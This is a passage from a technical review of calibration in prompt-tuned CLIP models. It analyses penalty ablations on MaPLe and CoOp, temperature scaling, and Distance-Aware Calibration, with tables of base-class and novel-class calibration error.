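Ahamed and colleagues tested their two penalties separately on MaPLe. One pushes the text embeddings of class names apart, and the other keeps each embedding near its zero-shot position. Separation alone raised the novel-class ECE from 6.18 to 6.80, while anchoring alone lowered it to 4.28. The 1.9-point fall is considerably larger than the 0.62-point rise, which could be chance. Separation still showed no benefit on novel classes, so the benefit described earlier is limited to base classes.

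Sharifdeen and colleagues work with logits instead of angles. With $m_i$ as the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one for training image $i$, their margin penalty over a batch is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha\,\text{mean}(m_i) + \beta\,\text{Var}(m_i)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. The first term rewards large margins, and the second keeps them similar across images. A second penalty, called moment matching, compares the base names' tuned embeddings with their zero-shot embeddings as a group:

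$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mom}} = \lVert \boldsymbol{\mu} - \boldsymbol{\mu}^{\text{clip}}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \boldsymbol{\Sigma} - \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{\text{clip}}\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean of the tuned embeddings and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how far and in which directions they spread. The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This penalty is a looser constraint than KgCoOp's. If two class names swapped embeddings, the mean and covariance would not change and the penalty would stay at zero, but every image of these two classes would get the other's label. Only the cross-entropy loss prevents such a swap.

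The ablation on MaPLe covers ten datasets. The paper reports that the margin penalty alone lowers the average novel-class error from 5.76 to 5.09, but both numbers are misleading. The 5.76 is an average over 11 datasets, including ImageNet, which the ablation leaves out. The 5.09 doesn't match the ten individual errors in the margin penalty's row, which average 6.15. Untreated MaPLe also averages 6.15 over the same ten datasets.

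| MaPLe variant | Average accuracy | Average ECE as printed | Average ECE from the ten cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 75.64 | – | 6.15 |
| Margin penalty | 75.74 | 5.09 | 6.15 |
| Margin penalty and individual anchoring | 74.65 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Margin penalty and moment matching | 75.63 | 4.48 | 4.48 |

The margin penalty alone therefore leaves the average error unchanged, but it raises the error from 11.67 to 15.76 on Flowers102 and from 12.16 to 13.92 on DTD, and lowers it from 11.68 to 6.01 on EuroSAT. The average over the nine datasets other than EuroSAT rises from 5.53 to 6.17, much like the increase Ahamed and colleagues found with their separation penalty.

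Sharifdeen and colleagues acknowledge that the margin penalty can raise the novel-class error. They explain that when the top prediction is wrong, maximising the margin widens the gap in favour of the wrong class. By their definition of the margin, this can't happen directly on a training image, because raising $m_i$ always favours the correct class. It could happen on novel images, which aren't used in the loss, if the prompt that widens margins on base classes also widens the gaps between novel class names.

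Adding moment matching lowers the error to 4.48 and leaves the average accuracy the same as without treatment, so the improvement on MaPLe comes mainly from changes in confidence rather than restored accuracy. The third row of the table replaces moment matching with a penalty on the distance between each tuned embedding and its zero-shot position, which also lowers the error. Most of the difference between these two variants comes from DTD, so there is only weak evidence that matching the group is better than anchoring each name. The table has no row for moment matching alone, so the margin penalty may contribute nothing to the result on novel classes.

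Adding both penalties to CoOp lowers its calibration error on novel classes from 12.45 to 4.79, while accuracy rises only from 68.32% to 69.28%. If untreated CoOp is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is 80.8%, compared with at most 74.1% with both penalties. Most of the improvement would then come from lower confidence, whereas with KgCoOp and DOR accuracy rose by about ten points. The size of the drop is uncertain, however, because the paper's uncorrected baseline mixes runs, as described earlier.

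Together, the ablations favour holding embeddings in place over separating them. Increasing the separation between class names does not help the novel classes, which counts against the claim that too little separation is the general problem with tuning.

### Rescaling after tuning

The remaining experiments leave the tuned prompt alone and change only the logit scale. They test whether overconfidence is just a matter of scale. If it is, a single number fitted on labelled images should remove it. Besides the temperature from held-out base images described earlier, Wang and colleagues fitted one to images of novel classes, which real users could not do. The caption of their results table swaps the labels of the two temperatures, but another table in the appendix confirms which is which.

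| Rescaling of CoOp | Base ECE | Novel ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 13.84 |
| One temperature from base images | 2.57 | 12.95 |
| One temperature from novel images | 13.05 | 7.56 |
| Distance-Aware Calibration | 2.95 | 7.00 |

A temperature fitted on base images hardly helps on novel classes because CoOp's confidence on base classes is already about right. A temperature fitted on novel images nearly halves the novel-class error but raises the base-class error to 13.05, more than four times its original value. CoOp thus needs a smaller logit scale for novel images than for base images.

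Even a scale fitted to the novel classes leaves an error of 7.56, well above zero-shot CLIP's 4.43, so uniform stretching of the logits explains only part of the miscalibration. Some predictions need more softening than others, which a single scale can't provide.

Other methods show the same conflict in reverse. The next table gives base-class and novel-class errors before and after two kinds of temperature scaling. The first pair of columns comes from the 2024 study, which set the temperature using held-out base images from each dataset, and the second pair comes from the 2025 study, which set it using ImageNet. Except for CoOp, the base-class averages after the first kind of scaling were computed from the values for individual datasets.

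| Method | 2024, unscaled | Scale from base images | 2025, unscaled | Scale from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 2.95 / 13.84 | 2.57 / 12.95 | 3.07 / 14.58 | 8.25 / 7.96 |
| CoCoOp | 3.71 / 6.29 | 3.25 / 9.18 | 3.60 / 6.14 | 9.12 / 4.81 |
| KgCoOp | 5.83 / 4.36 | 2.80 / 8.49 | 5.82 / 4.48 | 8.49 / 3.36 |
| PromptSRC | 3.76 / 3.84 | 2.52 / 6.77 | 3.75 / 4.15 | 6.74 / 3.48 |

KgCoOp is underconfident on base classes, so a temperature fitted on base-class images sharpens its probabilities. This halves the calibration error on base classes but nearly doubles it on novel classes, where the confidence had been about right. The temperature fitted on ImageNet lowers the error on novel classes and raises it on base classes for every method in the table. It lowers the novel-class error by softening the probabilities, so even KgCoOp and PromptSRC seem slightly overconfident on novel classes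 on average.

The conflict therefore extends beyond CoOp. Tuning raises accuracy much more on base classes than on novel ones, and a global scale cannot raise confidence on one group without changing it on the other.

#### A separate scale for each predicted class

Distance-Aware Calibration (DAC) gives each novel class its own scale. Wang and colleagues use the proximity score described earlier, which is high when a name lies close to its five nearest base names. For each novel class $c$, the correction factor is the proximity after tuning divided by the proximity before tuning:

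$$\gamma(c) = \frac{P(\mathbf{w}_c, \mathcal{W})}{P(\mathbf{w}_c^{\text{clip}}, \mathcal{W}^{\text{clip}})}$$

Here $\mathcal{W}$ and $\mathcal{W}^{\text{clip}}$ are the tuned and zero-shot embeddings of the base names. The method multiplies all of an image's logits by $\gamma(\hat{c})$, where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted class. For base classes the factor is 1, so their calibration does not change.

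Suppose a novel name has a cosine of 0.9 with each of its five nearest base names before tuning and 0.7 afterwards. Its proximity falls from 0.64 to 0.46, so the logit scale for images assigned to this class is multiplied by 0.72 and falls from 100 to 72. If an image's three logits are 28, 26 and 25 before this rescaling, its confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.74.

DAC lowers CoOp's novel-class error from 13.84 to 7.00 without any images of novel classes. The improvement is smaller for methods that start with lower errors: from 6.29 to 4.82 for CoCoOp, from 5.77 to 4.61 for MaPLe, and from 4.36 to 4.32 for KgCoOp. KgCoOp's penalty keeps the class names near their old positions, so its factors should be close to 1 and change the confidence very little.

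This result is weaker evidence than it appears for a link between overconfidence and the movement of class names. DAC softens predictions of novel classes in general, and it softens some classes more than others, depending on how far their names have moved. The temperature from novel images does only the general softening, and its calibration error of 7.56 is close to DAC's 7.00. Most of DAC's benefit could therefore come from general softening, with distance adding perhaps half a point. A fairer test would apply DAC's average factor to all novel classes and measure how much the calibration error rises.

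DAC also corrects some errors better than others. On DTD, it reduces CoOp's gap between confidence and accuracy from 41.6 to 11.4 points in the 0.9 confidence bin, but only from 30.3 to 24.1 in the 0.7 bin. Each bin contains different images before and after scaling, so these changes do not track a fixed group of predictions. On FGVCAircraft, the dataset with the largest error, DAC still leaves an ECE of 17.38. For FLYP, which changes all of CLIP's weights, the average ECE falls only from 13.27 to 10.40. Distances between class names cannot capture the changes that tuning makes to the image vectors.

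Density-Ratio Calibration adjusts confidence according to how close a test image is to the held-out images used for calibration. On ImageNet's novel classes, it lowered CoOp's error from 10.69 to 8.08, compared with 5.67 for DAC and 3.29 for the two together. But over all 11 datasets, it raised CoOp's average novel-class error to 15.23.

Rescaling also leaves CoOp's 12.6-point loss of accuracy on novel classes in place, whereas anchoring dictionary nouns during tuning cuts it to 2.3 points.
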